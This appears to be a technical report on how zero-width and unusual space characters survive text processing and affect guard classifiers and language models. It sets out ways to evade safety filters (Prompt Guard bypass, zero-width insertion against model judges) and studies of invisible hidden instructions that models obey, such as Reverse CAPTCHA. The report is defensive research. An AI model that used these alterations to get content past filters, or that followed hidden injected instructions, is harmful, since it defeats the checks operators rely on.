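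Li and colleagues tested chatbots by putting each character between the letters A and B and asking the chatbot to repeat the text exactly. DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat reproduced all 130 characters from typed input, and ChatGPT reproduced 32. Li and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's result to filtering, but the test cannot show whether the missing characters disappeared before the model read them, while it wrote its answer, or afterwards.

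Software that prepares text for training language models usually keeps these characters. Li and colleagues tested reconstructions of six well-known data-cleaning procedures and found that five removed none of the 130 characters and one removed seven. The procedure for scanned books in *Institutional Books* (2026) is more thorough. Even in its milder setting, it deletes the zero-width space and converts fifteen unusual spaces to U+0020. It keeps the zero-width joiner and non-joiner for the scripts that need them.

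### Losses across forty languages

Writing systems also affect how much of an alteration survives. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (Nemecek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines watermarks that replace characters with look-alikes or insert invisible ones. It calculates how much hidden information text could carry before and after common kinds of processing, using 1,012 sentences translated into 40 language varieties written in 24 scripts.

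The calculation assigns log₂ *k* bits to a choice among *k* possible forms of a character, including the original, so a space with one alternative carries one bit. In most of the languages, each gap between characters can stay empty or hold one of four invisible characters, which gives log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. English text could carry a total of 7.09 bits per character (4.78 from look-alikes and 2.30 from insertions), compared with 2.14 for Khmer.

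Nemecek and colleagues then applied two forms of Unicode normalization. They also simulated copying and pasting by applying NFC and deleting the zero-width characters. The last two columns below show how many characters a detector needed to recognise the watermark 95 percent of the time while wrongly flagging 1 percent of unmarked texts.

| Language | Kept after NFC | Kept after NFKC | Kept after simulated copying | Characters needed before copying | Characters needed after copying |
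|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 72% | 67% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Persian | 100% | 64% | 72% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 97% | 86% | 25% | 3.9 | 44 |
| Khmer | 100% | 94% | 26% | 5.0 | 62 |
| Lao | 100% | 94% | 24% | 3.9 | 93 |

Lao and Khmer letters have few look-alikes in Unicode, so a watermark in those languages depends mostly on invisible insertions and nearly vanishes when software deletes them. An English watermark loses the same insertions but keeps many look-alike letters. NFKC normalization removes many look-alikes, as the Unicode rules predict, but leaves the insertions untouched in every language. A more thorough process, which also merged look-alike letters and deleted the invisible characters, reduced the detector's performance to chance in all 40 languages.

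Most of the English total comes from letters, such as the Cyrillic а in place of the Latin a, so these percentages are not survival rates for spaces. The simulated copying also differs from what other researchers observed in real software. It deletes every zero-width character, though Li and colleagues recovered all of theirs from four websites. It also keeps every substituted space, though browsers often convert the no-break space. Nemecek and colleagues acknowledge that some tools keep zero-width characters and describe their simulation as the pessimistic case for insertions.

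In their study, honest text in 22 of the 40 languages already contained some of the invisible characters that the watermark would insert. The Persian sentences alone had 1,739 zero-width non-joiners.

Nemecek and colleagues measured visibility by rendering characters in specific fonts, again without human readers. Most of the substitutes that were nearly indistinguishable from the original replaced a space rather than a letter, though this count wrongly included a line-break character. Whether an inserted character was visible depended on the software that draws the text. In Arabic, where letters within a word connect, a zero-width space left the letters connected under two common text-drawing systems but separated them under a third with certain Apple fonts.

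### How much reaches the filter

These losses add a factor to the earlier calculation of successful evasions. Let *S* be the share of altered texts that reach the filter with the alteration intact. The overall success rate is then *S* × *E* × *R*, provided that the evasion rate *E* is measured only on texts that arrived intact and *R*, the share the model reads as intended, only on texts the filter missed. If 80 of 100 texts arrive intact, the filter misses 40 percent of them, and the model reads 75 percent of the missed texts as intended, then 24 attempts succeed, compared with 30 if all 100 had arrived intact.

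*S* depends mainly on the route. A program that sends a prompt directly to a model's interface can transmit any code point, so *S* can be close to 1. Web pages that an application downloads itself also tend to keep their characters, at least on the sites Li and colleagues tested. A person who copies a passage from a browser into a plain-text box will probably lose its no-break spaces, and text from a PDF may lose almost all of its unusual characters. Copying is therefore an obstacle mainly for altered text that has to pass through a person's clipboard.

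Appearance limits evasion even less. A visible oddity can stop an attempt only if someone looks at the text before the model acts on it, and many applications process prompts and retrieved documents without human review. The no-break space is hard for a reviewer to see in most fonts, though other spaces may be noticeable. An operator should not rely on either appearance or copying to stop an attempt, since a sender who controls the text's route can avoid the programs that clean it. Laboratory tests that feed altered text straight to a filter in effect set *S* to 1, so their evasion rates apply to that kind of sender.

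## Controlled tests of guard classifiers

A changed space can alter the label a guard classifier assigns, even though the classifier has no list of forbidden strings, because the tokenizer may split the text into different units. Researchers have shown this by inserting zero-width characters into words, and the size of the effect depends heavily on the tokenizer. In the most recent test, a commercial safety judge still flagged at least nine in ten of the requests it had flagged before the alteration. None of these tests replaced an ordinary space with a no-break, narrow no-break or figure space, so there are only predictions about the effect of substitution.

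### How the tokenizer changes the input

*Fall of Giants* (Pajola and Conti, 2021), a study of commercial text services, calls the conversion of text into numbers "indexing". The developer fixes a vocabulary in advance, and the tokenizer replaces each unit of text with the number of its vocabulary entry. Problems arise when a text contains a unit that is not in the vocabulary.

Suppose a school wants to flag messages about food orders. It uses a very simple classifier with two words in its vocabulary, "cold" and "pizza". The classifier counts each word, multiplies the counts by weights learned in training, and adds the results:

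score = 0.2 × count("cold") + 2.0 × count("pizza")

The classifier flags any message that scores above 1, so it flags "cold pizza", which scores 2.2. If someone inserts a zero-width space in the middle of "pizza", the phrase looks the same to a reader, but the altered word is not in the vocabulary. A tokenizer that drops unrecognised words leaves only "cold", which scores 0.2, so the classifier does not flag the message.

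Other tokenizers replace an unrecognised word with a marker. The same marker stands for every word outside the vocabulary, including rare surnames and misspellings, so it gives the classifier little information about pizza. A tokenizer that uses single characters as its units drops or marks only the inserted character and keeps the five letters.

Most current language models use a vocabulary of word pieces. A common word such as "pizza" usually has its own entry, while the tokenizer builds rarer words from shorter pieces. A character inserted into "pizza" can make the tokenizer split that word too, for example into "piz" and "za" with something between them. The classifier's training data may contain "pizza" thousands of times but never that sequence of pieces.

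Some of these vocabularies start from bytes, the units in which computers store text. Hugging Face's *Normalizers*, the documentation of a widely used tokenizer library, explains that the scheme introduced with the language model GPT-2 assigns a symbol to each of the 256 possible byte values. Such a tokenizer can therefore encode any input. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text, the ordinary space takes one byte, the no-break space two, and the figure, narrow no-break and zero-width spaces three each. The model receives each of these characters as different input unless an earlier step replaces them.

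The table shows what could happen to "cold pizza" under each approach if the tokenizer splits words only at ordinary spaces and its vocabulary contains neither unusual character.

| Treatment | Zero-width space inside "pizza" | No-break space between the words |
|---|---|---|
| Word vocabulary, unrecognised words dropped | cold | Nothing |
| Word vocabulary, unrecognised words marked | cold + unknown | One unknown |
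| Character vocabulary, unrecognised characters dropped | cold pizza | coldpizza |
| Character vocabulary, unrecognised characters marked | cold piz + unknown + za | cold + unknown + pizza |
| Unusual character turned into an ordinary space | cold piz za | cold pizza |
| Byte-based pieces | cold piz + three bytes + za | cold + two bytes + pizza |

Dropping the unusual character repairs the insertion but joins the words in the substitution, and turning it into an ordinary space does the reverse.

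Different inputs can still receive the same label. Large classifiers use the whole message, and one trained on misspelled or badly formatted text may have learned to give "piz" and "za" much the same meaning as "pizza". The table shows where a label could change, but measuring how often it does requires a test.

### Cleaning steps inside tokenizers

Many tokenizers clean text before splitting it, which can remove the difference between space characters. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is still a common starting point for text classifiers. According to Hugging Face, its tokenizer removes control characters and replaces every kind of whitespace with an ordinary space. This cleaning is on by default, but developers can turn it off. If the tokenizer's definition of whitespace follows Unicode's, a no-break space between "cold" and "pizza" becomes an ordinary space, and the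 classifier receives the same input as it would for the unaltered phrase.

Hugging Face does not specify whether the cleaning step also removes format controls, such as the zero-width space. If the step removes them, it restores "pizza". Otherwise, the zero-width space stays in the word.

SentencePiece, an open-source tokenizer from Google, normalizes text by default with a variant of NFKC. SentencePiece's *Use custom normalization rule* lists five ready-made rules:

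| Rule | Effect |
|---|---|
| nmt_nfkc (default) | NFKC, plus further normalization around spaces |
| nfkc | NFKC |
| nmt_nfkc_cf | The default, plus case folding |
| nfkc_cf | NFKC, plus case folding |
| identity | No normalization |

Any of the first four rules should turn all three no-break characters from the earlier sections into ordinary spaces, while "identity" leaves them unchanged. The developer chooses a rule when training the tokenizer, and SentencePiece stores it in the model file and applies it whenever someone uses the model. Two guard classifiers that use SentencePiece can therefore treat a no-break space differently. An operator who has the model file can check how it treats these characters with a SentencePiece command that applies the stored rule to a text and prints the result.

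Developers can also write their own rules, including rules that delete a character. The default rule's extra handling of spaces may change the zero-width space, which plain NFKC leaves in place, but the documentation's short description does not specify how.

The extra handling comes from machine translation software, and other libraries have their own versions. Unity is a game engine that can run language models, and its documentation page *Class NmtNormalizer* describes a step that filters out control characters and converts various whitespace and special characters to standard spaces. In Hugging Face's example for its version, the input has a control character between "Hello" and "World", and the output has an ordinary space there. If the step treated a zero-width space the same way, it would split "pizza" in two, as in the table above.

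### Six small classifiers

Pajola and Conti tested the tokenizer's role directly by training six classifiers to label tweets as positive or negative. They set aside a fifth of their 1.6 million labelled tweets for testing. From the negative tweets in this test set, they kept about 75,000 that contained at least one word an automatic sentiment tool rated negative. They then inserted zero-width characters into those words. One version had a single character in the middle of each word, and another had a character between every pair of adjacent letters.

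Four of the classifiers were recurrent neural networks, which process a text one unit at a time. They differed only in their vocabulary and in how they handled unrecognised units. The last three columns show the share of negative tweets that each network wrongly labelled positive.

| Vocabulary | Unrecognised units | Original tweets | One insertion per negative word | Insertions between all letters |
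|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | Dropped | 5.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Characters | Marked unknown | 7.6% | 12.5% | 21.3% |
| Words | Dropped | 6.9% | 37.8% | 37.2% |
| Words | Marked unknown | 6.3% | 37.3% | 36.6% |

The pattern fits well with how each tokenizer handles insertions. With a word vocabulary, a single insertion makes the word unrecognisable, so more insertions in that word have no further effect. With a character vocabulary that includes an unknown marker, each insertion adds another marker and errors keep rising. With a character vocabulary that has no such marker, the tokenizer discards the insertions and the network does no worse than before.

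The error rate of the network in the first row fell from 5.3 to 3.7 percent on the altered tweets. If the tokenizer had dropped only the inserted characters, the network would have received the original tweets and made the same errors. The altered tweets probably differed in some other small way, perhaps because the program split them into words and joined them again. A difference of this size hardly matters beside a rise of 30 percentage points, but it would matter in a study of small effects.

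The other two classifiers were linear, like the pizza example. Their error rates rose from 12–15 percent to 27–30 percent with insertions between all letters. One used a character vocabulary and dropped whatever it did not recognise, but this protected it no better than the one based on words. It counted sequences of up to five characters as well as single ones, and an insertion breaks up most of the longer sequences.

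Even the worst network labelled more than 60 percent of the altered tweets correctly. Pajola and Conti suggest that a tweet's tone often comes from several words together, so hiding the openly negative words does not always hide the tone.

### Twelve commercial services in 2021

Pajola and Conti then tested twelve services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft without knowing how they worked internally. They started with 1,430 tweets that the compilers of a research collection had labelled as hateful, and kept the 1,094 in which the sentiment tool found a negative word. They gave each service the original and the two altered forms of every remaining tweet.

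| Type of service | Number | Strongly affected | Weakly affected | Resistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech detectors | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Tone and personality analysis | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentiment analysis | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Translation | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The insertions affected eleven of the twelve services, eight of them strongly. In one example, Google Translate turned an English threat into an Italian expression of affection.

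The figure of eleven in twelve overstates the danger to content filters. Pajola and Conti counted a service as vulnerable if the insertions changed its scores at all, and the scores changed little for the two hate-speech detectors, the services most like today's guard classifiers. With insertions between all letters, the median toxicity score fell from 0.95 to 0.83 for Google's detector and from 0.99 to 0.86 for Microsoft's. A website that removed comments scoring above 0.8 would still have removed the median tweet in both cases.

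However, a median does not give the evasion rate, which is the share of tweets that scored below a website's threshold. That share depends on the spread of the scores and on the threshold. Pajola and Conti also ran Microsoft's detector with an option that corrects spelling before the analysis, which may have repaired some of the altered words. If so, a customer who left the option off would have had less protection.

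The researchers suggest that the two detectors resisted because they used character vocabularies, which suit the misspellings common on social media. The results on the small networks make this a reasonable guess, but the researchers could not inspect the services to check it.

The study also cannot show which character caused a given change, because the program picked each insertion at random from a list of 24 zero-width characters. A tokenizer may recognise some of these and not others. Pajola and Conti informed all four companies before publication, so the results may soon have been out of date. The results are best read as evidence that widely used text services had this weakness in 2021, before companies began putting guard classifiers around chatbots.

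### Prompt Guard and its replacement

The OECD's *Meta's AI Safety Model Vulnerability Exposed* (2024) reports that in July 2024 Aman Priyanshu of the security company Robust Intelligence found that adding ordinary spaces and leaving out punctuation defeated Meta's Prompt Guard. Prompt Guard is a classifier for prompt injections and jailbreaks (prompts meant to override a model's safety rules). SC Media, a security news site, reported that Meta had acknowledged the problem and was working on a fix.

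Meta released Prompt Guard 2 on April 29, 2025 (*Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy*, 2025). It comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Both label a text as benign or malicious, without the first version's separate "injection" label. Meta recommends in its developer guide, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, that users of the first version switch to the new one.

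According to the *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, Meta modified the tokenizer to resist attacks that insert whitespace or break words into fragments. It expanded the training data, which now include attacks that its own testers had used against earlier versions, and changed the training objective to reduce false alarms on unfamiliar text. Meta also narrowed the definition of an attack, so that Prompt Guard 2 should label a prompt as malicious only if it contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions.

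Meta tested the models on a private set of English jailbreaks, with the threshold set so that 1 percent of harmless prompts caused a false alarm. The original model caught 21.2 percent of the attacks, the larger new model 97.5 percent and the smaller new model 88.7 percent. Meta attributes this rise to the new training objective. The model card does not report a separate test on altered whitespace, so these figures do not show how much the new tokenizer helps. To show that, Meta would have to publish results for the same attacks with and without inserted spaces, ideally with both the old and new tokenizers.

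SpecterOps' *Tokenization Confusion* (2025), published about a month after the release, argues that the way Prompt Guard 2's new tokenizer divides text can still lead the classifier to mislabel malicious prompts.

Other guardrails have similar problems with altered characters. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested six guardrails. Several alterations, including zero-width insertion, had average evasion rates between 44 and 76 percent, but the researchers did not rigorously measure whether the altered prompts still worked.

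### Model judges in 2026

Developers increasingly use general-purpose language models as filters, by giving the model questions about a message and acting on its answers. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) compared five such judges with JEV, a commercial system from TypeSafe AI that returns only a probability for each possible answer. The five were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and three versions of the Chinese model GLM. One of the study's many conditions was a harmful request with a zero-width space inserted between every two characters.

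The researchers used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection for testing safety measures. Each judge answered four yes-or-no questions about a message, such as whether it asked for help with breaking the law, and rated how severe the possible harm was. A message passed only if the probability of "yes" was below 0.35 on all four questions. All other messages were sent to human review, sent to a support service or blocked automatically.

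Before any alteration, the six judges caught between 79 and 89 of the 100 harmful requests. They also wrongly stopped between 9 and 27 percent of harmless requests, and JEV had the highest rate, at 27 percent. Of the 79 harmful requests JEV caught, at most 7 (9 percent) got through when zero-width spaces were added.

Li, Huang and colleagues measure success only on requests that a judge had originally caught. The evasion rate *E* defined earlier counts all disallowed samples, including those that a filter misses anyway. If *c* is the share missed before the alteration and *a* is the share of the caught requests that then get through, the highest possible value is:

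*E* = *c* + *a* × (1 − *c*)

For JEV, *c* is 0.21 and *a* is at most 7/79, so *E* is at most 0.28. Three quarters of that figure would come from requests that JEV missed in their ordinary form. A report that JEV "let through 28 percent of altered requests" could therefore be accurate but very misleading about the effect of zero-width spaces.

The same caution applies to the small networks of 2021. The word-based network with the highest error rate mislabelled 37.8 percent of the altered tweets, but it had already mislabelled 6.9 percent of the originals, so the insertions raised its error rate by about 31 percentage points.

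JEV's result also has a margin of error. If 7 of 79 requests get through, the true rate for similar requests could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 15 percent. Li, Huang and colleagues checked for random variation by sending unaltered messages to each judge again. JEV's decision changed in 1 percent of the repeats, and the five language-model judges' decisions changed in about 5 to 9 percent. An apparent evasion rate of 5 percent for those five could therefore be noise. The 2021 study of commercial services reported no such check.

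The researchers lowercased each request before inserting the zero-width spaces, then compared the result with the original request. Any change could therefore come from the lost capitals, although the dozens of inserted characters seem a more likely cause. A lowercase version without insertions would have separated the two effects.

The measure also leaves out partial successes. A request that moved from an automatic block to human review still counted as caught, even though the judge's confidence had dropped. This is the right way to count if reviewers are attentive, but an operator who ignores the review queue would have a higher evasion rate than the one measured.

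For the language-model judges, the study concludes only that neither they nor JEV was more robust across five alterations, which included a Chinese translation and the zero-width spaces. The study also included Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2, two purpose-built classifiers from Meta, but did not test them in this condition because they return a single label and cannot answer the four questions. The newest zero-width test therefore provides no evidence about small, specialised classifiers, which operators often choose because they are cheap to run.

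### No test of substituted spaces

The tests cover zero-width insertions and additional ordinary spaces. None of the twelve alterations Hackett and colleagues tried replaced ordinary spaces with no-break, narrow no-break or figure spaces. Pajola and Conti inserted only zero-width characters, and so did Li, Huang and colleagues in the condition above. The extra spaces that defeated the first Prompt Guard were ordinary spaces (U+0020), so normalizing unusual spaces would not have changed them.

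According to their documentation, the BERT and SentencePiece tokenizers convert no-break spaces to ordinary spaces by default, so replacing an ordinary space with a no-break space should not change the classifier's label.

For a byte-based tokenizer without that step, the inputs differ, and the documentation does not settle the question. The effect may well be smaller than with zero-width insertions, because a substitution keeps the letters of each word together. No-break spaces are also common in ordinary writing, judging by Czuma's figures for biomedical abstracts, so the training data of a classifier trained on web text probably included many of them. Narrow no-break and figure spaces are rarer in most kinds of text, so a classifier may be less likely to have learned that they separate words.

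Many tokenizers attach the space before a word to the word itself, so " pizza" and "pizza" have different vocabulary entries. Replacing the spaces in a text with a different space character could therefore change the entry for every word that follows a space. Testing is needed to determine how much this affects a trained classifier.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could send a guard classifier the same prompts with ordinary spaces and with one substitute space character at a time, and repeat the unaltered prompts to measure random variation. They could make the same substitutions in harmless prompts to see whether the classifier raises false alarms on French or scientific text. Detecting a small effect would take a large sample. If the classifier caught 100 prompts with ordinary spaces and still caught all of them after the substitution, the true rate at which prompts get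 through could still be as high as 3 percent, because at that rate none would get through in about one sample of 100 in twenty. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 such prompts for each character.

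## Tests of whether language models read the altered text

Current models can usually read altered text if the only change is extra space between words, and the strongest can also read text with invisible characters inserted throughout. Following a separate message written entirely in invisible characters is a different ability. In one 2026 study, models almost never followed such messages without hints or tools, but in another, several chatbots followed them without hints.

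A model can do very well at reading oddly spaced sentences and still fail completely at recovering sentences hidden in invisible characters. For example, a test could replace the ordinary spaces in "What is the capital of France?" with no-break spaces. A model that answers "Paris" has read the question despite the change. Another test could leave the question as it is and add invisible characters that encode a second instruction, such as a request to answer in Italian. A model that answers "Parigi" has followed the hidden instruction, while a model that answers "Paris" has either missed the instruction or ignored it.

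### Extra spaces between and inside words

Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Uncanny Valley*, gave models two versions of a long document and asked which lines were missing from the second. In a control experiment, they randomly replaced spaces between words with two spaces or with a space and a tab. The models' scores stayed largely unchanged. This suggests that models don't need exactly one ordinary space between words, though the experiment did not include no-break spaces.

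The main experiment put ordinary spaces inside words, at eleven levels from no added spaces to a space between every pair of adjacent letters. The researchers tested eight versions of commercial and open models on 100 documents each from contracts, code changes and school maths problems. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst at moderate levels and partly recovered when every letter was separated. Tong and colleagues suggest that these models process normal text word by word and fully separated text letter by letter, and that a mixture of whole and broken words suits neither method.

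The damage also depended on the task. Finding a missing line requires an exact comparison of two long texts. On 500 school maths problems, given one at a time, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed close to their best scores at every level, while Gemini 3 Flash's scores again dipped and recovered. An altered prompt is probably more like a maths problem, because the model has to understand a short request, not match it letter for letter.

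Some open models are more sensitive to spacing. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that small spacing irregularities around questions and answer options had a measurable and sometimes substantial effect on results. A changed answer does not always mean that the model failed to read the question, since a trivial change to the input may switch the answer when two options have nearly equal probability.

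### How models put broken words back together

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept the text the same and changed only how it was split into tokens. They tested random splits and splits into single characters on 20 benchmarks. The table shows how much of its normal performance each model kept on average.

| Model | Random division | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
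| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models that did better on normal text also declined less on the altered text. All three had undergone instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Models without this training gave garbled replies to input divided into single characters, though some replies showed that the model had identified the topic. Zheng and colleagues conclude that both kinds of model treat the unusual division as misspelling, which an untuned model then reproduces.

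In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the original words in the numbers that a model computes at each layer. From input split into single characters, they recovered between 51 and 97 percent of the original units, depending on the model and the test. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed the components for these units from the early layers, so the models were using the rebuilt words to answer.

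The recovery score does not predict which models lose more accuracy on single-character input. Qwen2.5-7B had a recovery score of 51 to 55 percent and lost 2 to 9 percentage points of accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B had a higher score, 56 to 71 percent, but lost 31 to 36 points.

### Invisible characters throughout a text

Invisible insertions also add meaningless units between the pieces of a word. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested this as a defence against cheating in online exams. They inserted one, two or three invisible characters after every visible one, so a student would see a normal question but a chatbot would receive a cluttered one. The table gives accuracy on school maths problems. "Thinking" means the model worked through the problem at length before answering.

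| Model | Unaltered | One insertion | Two insertions | Three insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 82.2% | 61.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 96.4% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, not thinking | 94.1% | 43.4% | 4.7% | 2.6% |

With three characters inserted per original character, only a quarter of the text is meaningful, but DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved seven in ten problems. The method protects exams only against weaker models.

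Most of the loss in accuracy comes from the added characters. When Zhuo and colleagues split unaltered problems into single characters, Qwen3-30B without thinking still solved 91.4 percent. Llama-3.1-70B solved 88.3 percent of the split problems but only 10 percent of those with one insertion per character.

These scores also understate what the models can read. When the researchers told Qwen3-30B that the text contained meaningless characters, its accuracy without thinking rose from 43.4 to 66 percent, and a worked example raised it to 78.8 percent. Accuracy fell to 5.2 percent when each problem followed a long passage of irrelevant background and the text had one insertion after every character, although the same passage without insertions made almost no difference.

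The effect of zero-width characters also depends on the language. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained fourteen small models that differed only in their tokenizers and tested them on 40 easy questions in each of five languages. With zero-width characters in the text, the models lost an average of 24 percent of their original accuracy in Persian and none in Chinese. They had originally answered about 78 percent of the Persian questions correctly, so the loss brought them down to about 59 percent. Altıntaş and colleagues attribute the difference to Persian's use of both spaces and invisible joining characters, which misplaced insertions can disrupt.

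The loss in Persian ranged from 9 to 38 percent, depending on the tokenizer. It was smallest with a multilingual BERT tokenizer, which removes or converts zero-width characters before the model receives them. With only 40 questions, each one counts for 2.5 percentage points, so small differences between tokenizers mean little.

The same study measured the effect of deleting spaces from English questions, as some tokenizers do with spaces they don't recognise. The models lost 17 percent of their accuracy, so even these small models could usually still answer.

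Researchers disagree about whether larger models read altered text better. Zhuo and colleagues found that larger models consistently did better within each model family. Altıntaş and colleagues trained one design at 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and found average losses of 26, 26 and 22 percent across all their alterations, which included misspellings and decorative letters. The difference may arise because their models had no instruction tuning, which Zheng and colleagues found made models more robust. *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models* (Sarabamoun, 2025) tested seven open models and found that vulnerability varied widely and did not correlate with size.

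### The Reverse CAPTCHA study

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested whether language models follow instructions that people cannot see. The test used 30 trivia questions, each with an invisible instruction to give a specific wrong answer. A model "complied" if its output contained that wrong answer and not the correct one.

Graves tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic. He used two ways of writing the hidden text and four conditions for each:

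| Condition | What the model was told | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | Nothing | Plain |
| Partial hint | Which code points carried a hidden instruction | Plain |
| Full hint | The complete decoding rules | Plain |
| Full hint, hostile wording | The complete decoding rules | Also told the model to ignore earlier instructions |

A control version without hidden text brought the total to nine versions of each question, or 270 cases. Graves ran every case at least three times per model, with and without a tool that let the model write and run Python code, and graded 8,308 outputs. The next table shows compliance across all eight conditions with hidden text.

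| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |

The tool raised compliance for every model, and all five increases were statistically significant. With the tool, a model can write a short program to convert the characters instead of having to recognise the message in a long run of unfamiliar units. Graves observed this in most of the compliant answers. The two companies' models also differed in which encoding of the hidden text they could decode, so a model that fails with one encoding may succeed with the other.

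The models answered 62 to 90 percent of the control questions correctly, depending on the model and whether it had the tool. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 82 percent without the tool to 62 percent with it. Graves attributes this drop to the automatic grader failing to recognise long answers as correct, rather than to a loss of knowledge. The grader may also have missed some long answers that followed the hidden instruction, which would make the compliance rates with the tool slightly too low.

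Hostile wording lowered compliance from 32.0 to 23.9 percent for Claude Opus 4 and from 11.8 to 6.1 percent for GPT-5.2, but raised it from 43.7 to 59.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. The comparison is uneven because hostile wording always came with the full decoding rules, while the figures for plain wording appear to be averages across all three levels of hint, including no hint. Sonnet's increase may come from the better hints. The decreases for Opus and GPT-5.2 are more convincing because they occurred despite the better hints.

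### Capability and spontaneous susceptibility

Six of the eight conditions in the compliance table included a hint, so its figures do not measure how often a model would obey invisible text it came across by chance. Without hints or the tool, no model complied more than 1.1 percent of the time. With the tool but no hints, rates ranged from 0 to 11 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 complied 71.2 percent of the time overall, so its rate in the hinted conditions must have averaged more than 90 percent if all eight conditions carried equal weight. Compliance reached 98 to 100 percent in the most susceptible combinations of model, tool and hint.

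Graves says the hinted results measure capability and the unhinted ones measure spontaneous susceptibility. The hints were in the system prompt, the instructions an operator gives a model before the conversation starts. Someone who controls only a web page or an email can't write there. Graves also considers an attacker who can influence those instructions, for example through the description of an outside tool the model uses. The hinted rates would be relevant to that attacker but would greatly overstate the danger from an ordinary document.

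The low rates without hints do not hold for all newer chatbots. In *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026) hid an instruction in homework assignments so that teachers could tell when a student had pasted one into a chatbot. The instruction, written in Tags block characters, was to begin the response with a reminder about academic integrity and end it with a fixed code. They gave the models no hints and tested each one twelve times, finishing by July 31, 2026.

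Six of the thirteen model configurations never produced the code. The leading commercial chatbots, including Claude and Gemini, produced it most reliably. Twelve trials leave a wide margin of error, so a model that complied every time could have a true rate as low as 78 percent, and one that never complied could have a true rate as high as 22 percent. Aiersilan and colleagues based their ratings on company announcements and security reports as well as experimental results.

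Several differences between the two studies could explain the gap, including the models they tested. Graves's instruction contradicted the visible question, while the homework instruction only added something to the answer, so a model could obey it and still do what the student asked. Aiersilan and colleagues tested the commercial models through the companies' own chat applications, whereas Graves connected to the models directly.

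A model that did not comply may have received the hidden text without acting on it, or the service may have deleted the characters first. Neither study can reliably distinguish these cases. Both also placed the hidden text in the user's message, where models are normally meant to follow instructions. Compliance might be lower if the text were in a web page that the model fetched, especially if its developer had trained it to treat such pages as information, not commands.

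### Unreadable text and stronger models

A model cannot act on text it cannot read, which is a good reason to discount evasion rates for heavily altered text when the model is weak. Qwen3-30B, for example, solved almost none of the maths problems when they had three insertions per character.

It is a much weaker reason to dismiss light alterations, such as a single changed space in a listed phrase. Models handle extra spacing between words well, so *R*, the share of missed texts that the model reads as intended, is probably close to 1 for such alterations, though none of these studies measured it for no-break, narrow no-break or figure spaces.

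*R* can also rise while the filter stays the same. Suppose a filter misses 40 percent of altered prompts, and estimate *R* roughly as a model's accuracy with one insertion per character divided by its accuracy on unaltered text. For Qwen3-30B without thinking, *R* would be 0.46 and about 18 percent of attempts would succeed. If the operator replaced it with DeepSeek-Reasoner, *R* would be 0.94 and about 38 percent would succeed. Real prompts would give different values, but an operator who upgrades a model or lets it run code should repeat any test that relied on the old model's failure to read altered text.

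A guard classifier should miss fewer altered prompts if it is built on a model that reads them as well as the chatbot does, so the risk is greatest when a small classifier is paired with a much stronger chatbot. The reading tests used maths problems, trivia and other harmless tasks, and a model that understands a disallowed request may still refuse it.

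## Unusual spaces in model outputs

Language models sometimes write unusual spaces unprompted. Since April 2025, users have reported narrow no-break spaces (U+202F) in text from several OpenAI models. These users complained of cramped text and suspected watermarks, not filter failures, but an exact-match filter that does not normalize text would miss a listed phrase if one of these characters replaced an ordinary space in it. Researchers have also tested other spacing changes on AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a language model wrote a passage. Extra ordinary spaces usually made the detectors less accurate, whereas zero-width spaces made most of them flag more machine-written text.

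### The watermark dispute

In April 2025 Rumi Technologies, an academic integrity start-up, reported narrow no-break spaces in text from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. According to Aragon Research's *Unseen Marks*, Rumi found them particularly in longer outputs, such as essays. The older GPT-4o did not produce them, according to *unveiling hidden unicode characters in openais chatgpt models*, an article on a Windows users' forum.

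Rumi suspected a watermark because the placement looked systematic. OpenAI had also reportedly begun testing image watermarks shortly before. Willison (2024), commenting on a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, noted that the company had had working prototypes of a text watermark for about two years without releasing one. According to the investigation, OpenAI had a commercial reason for holding back, since nearly 30 percent of ChatGPT users in a company survey said they would use it less if it had watermarks and a rival did not.

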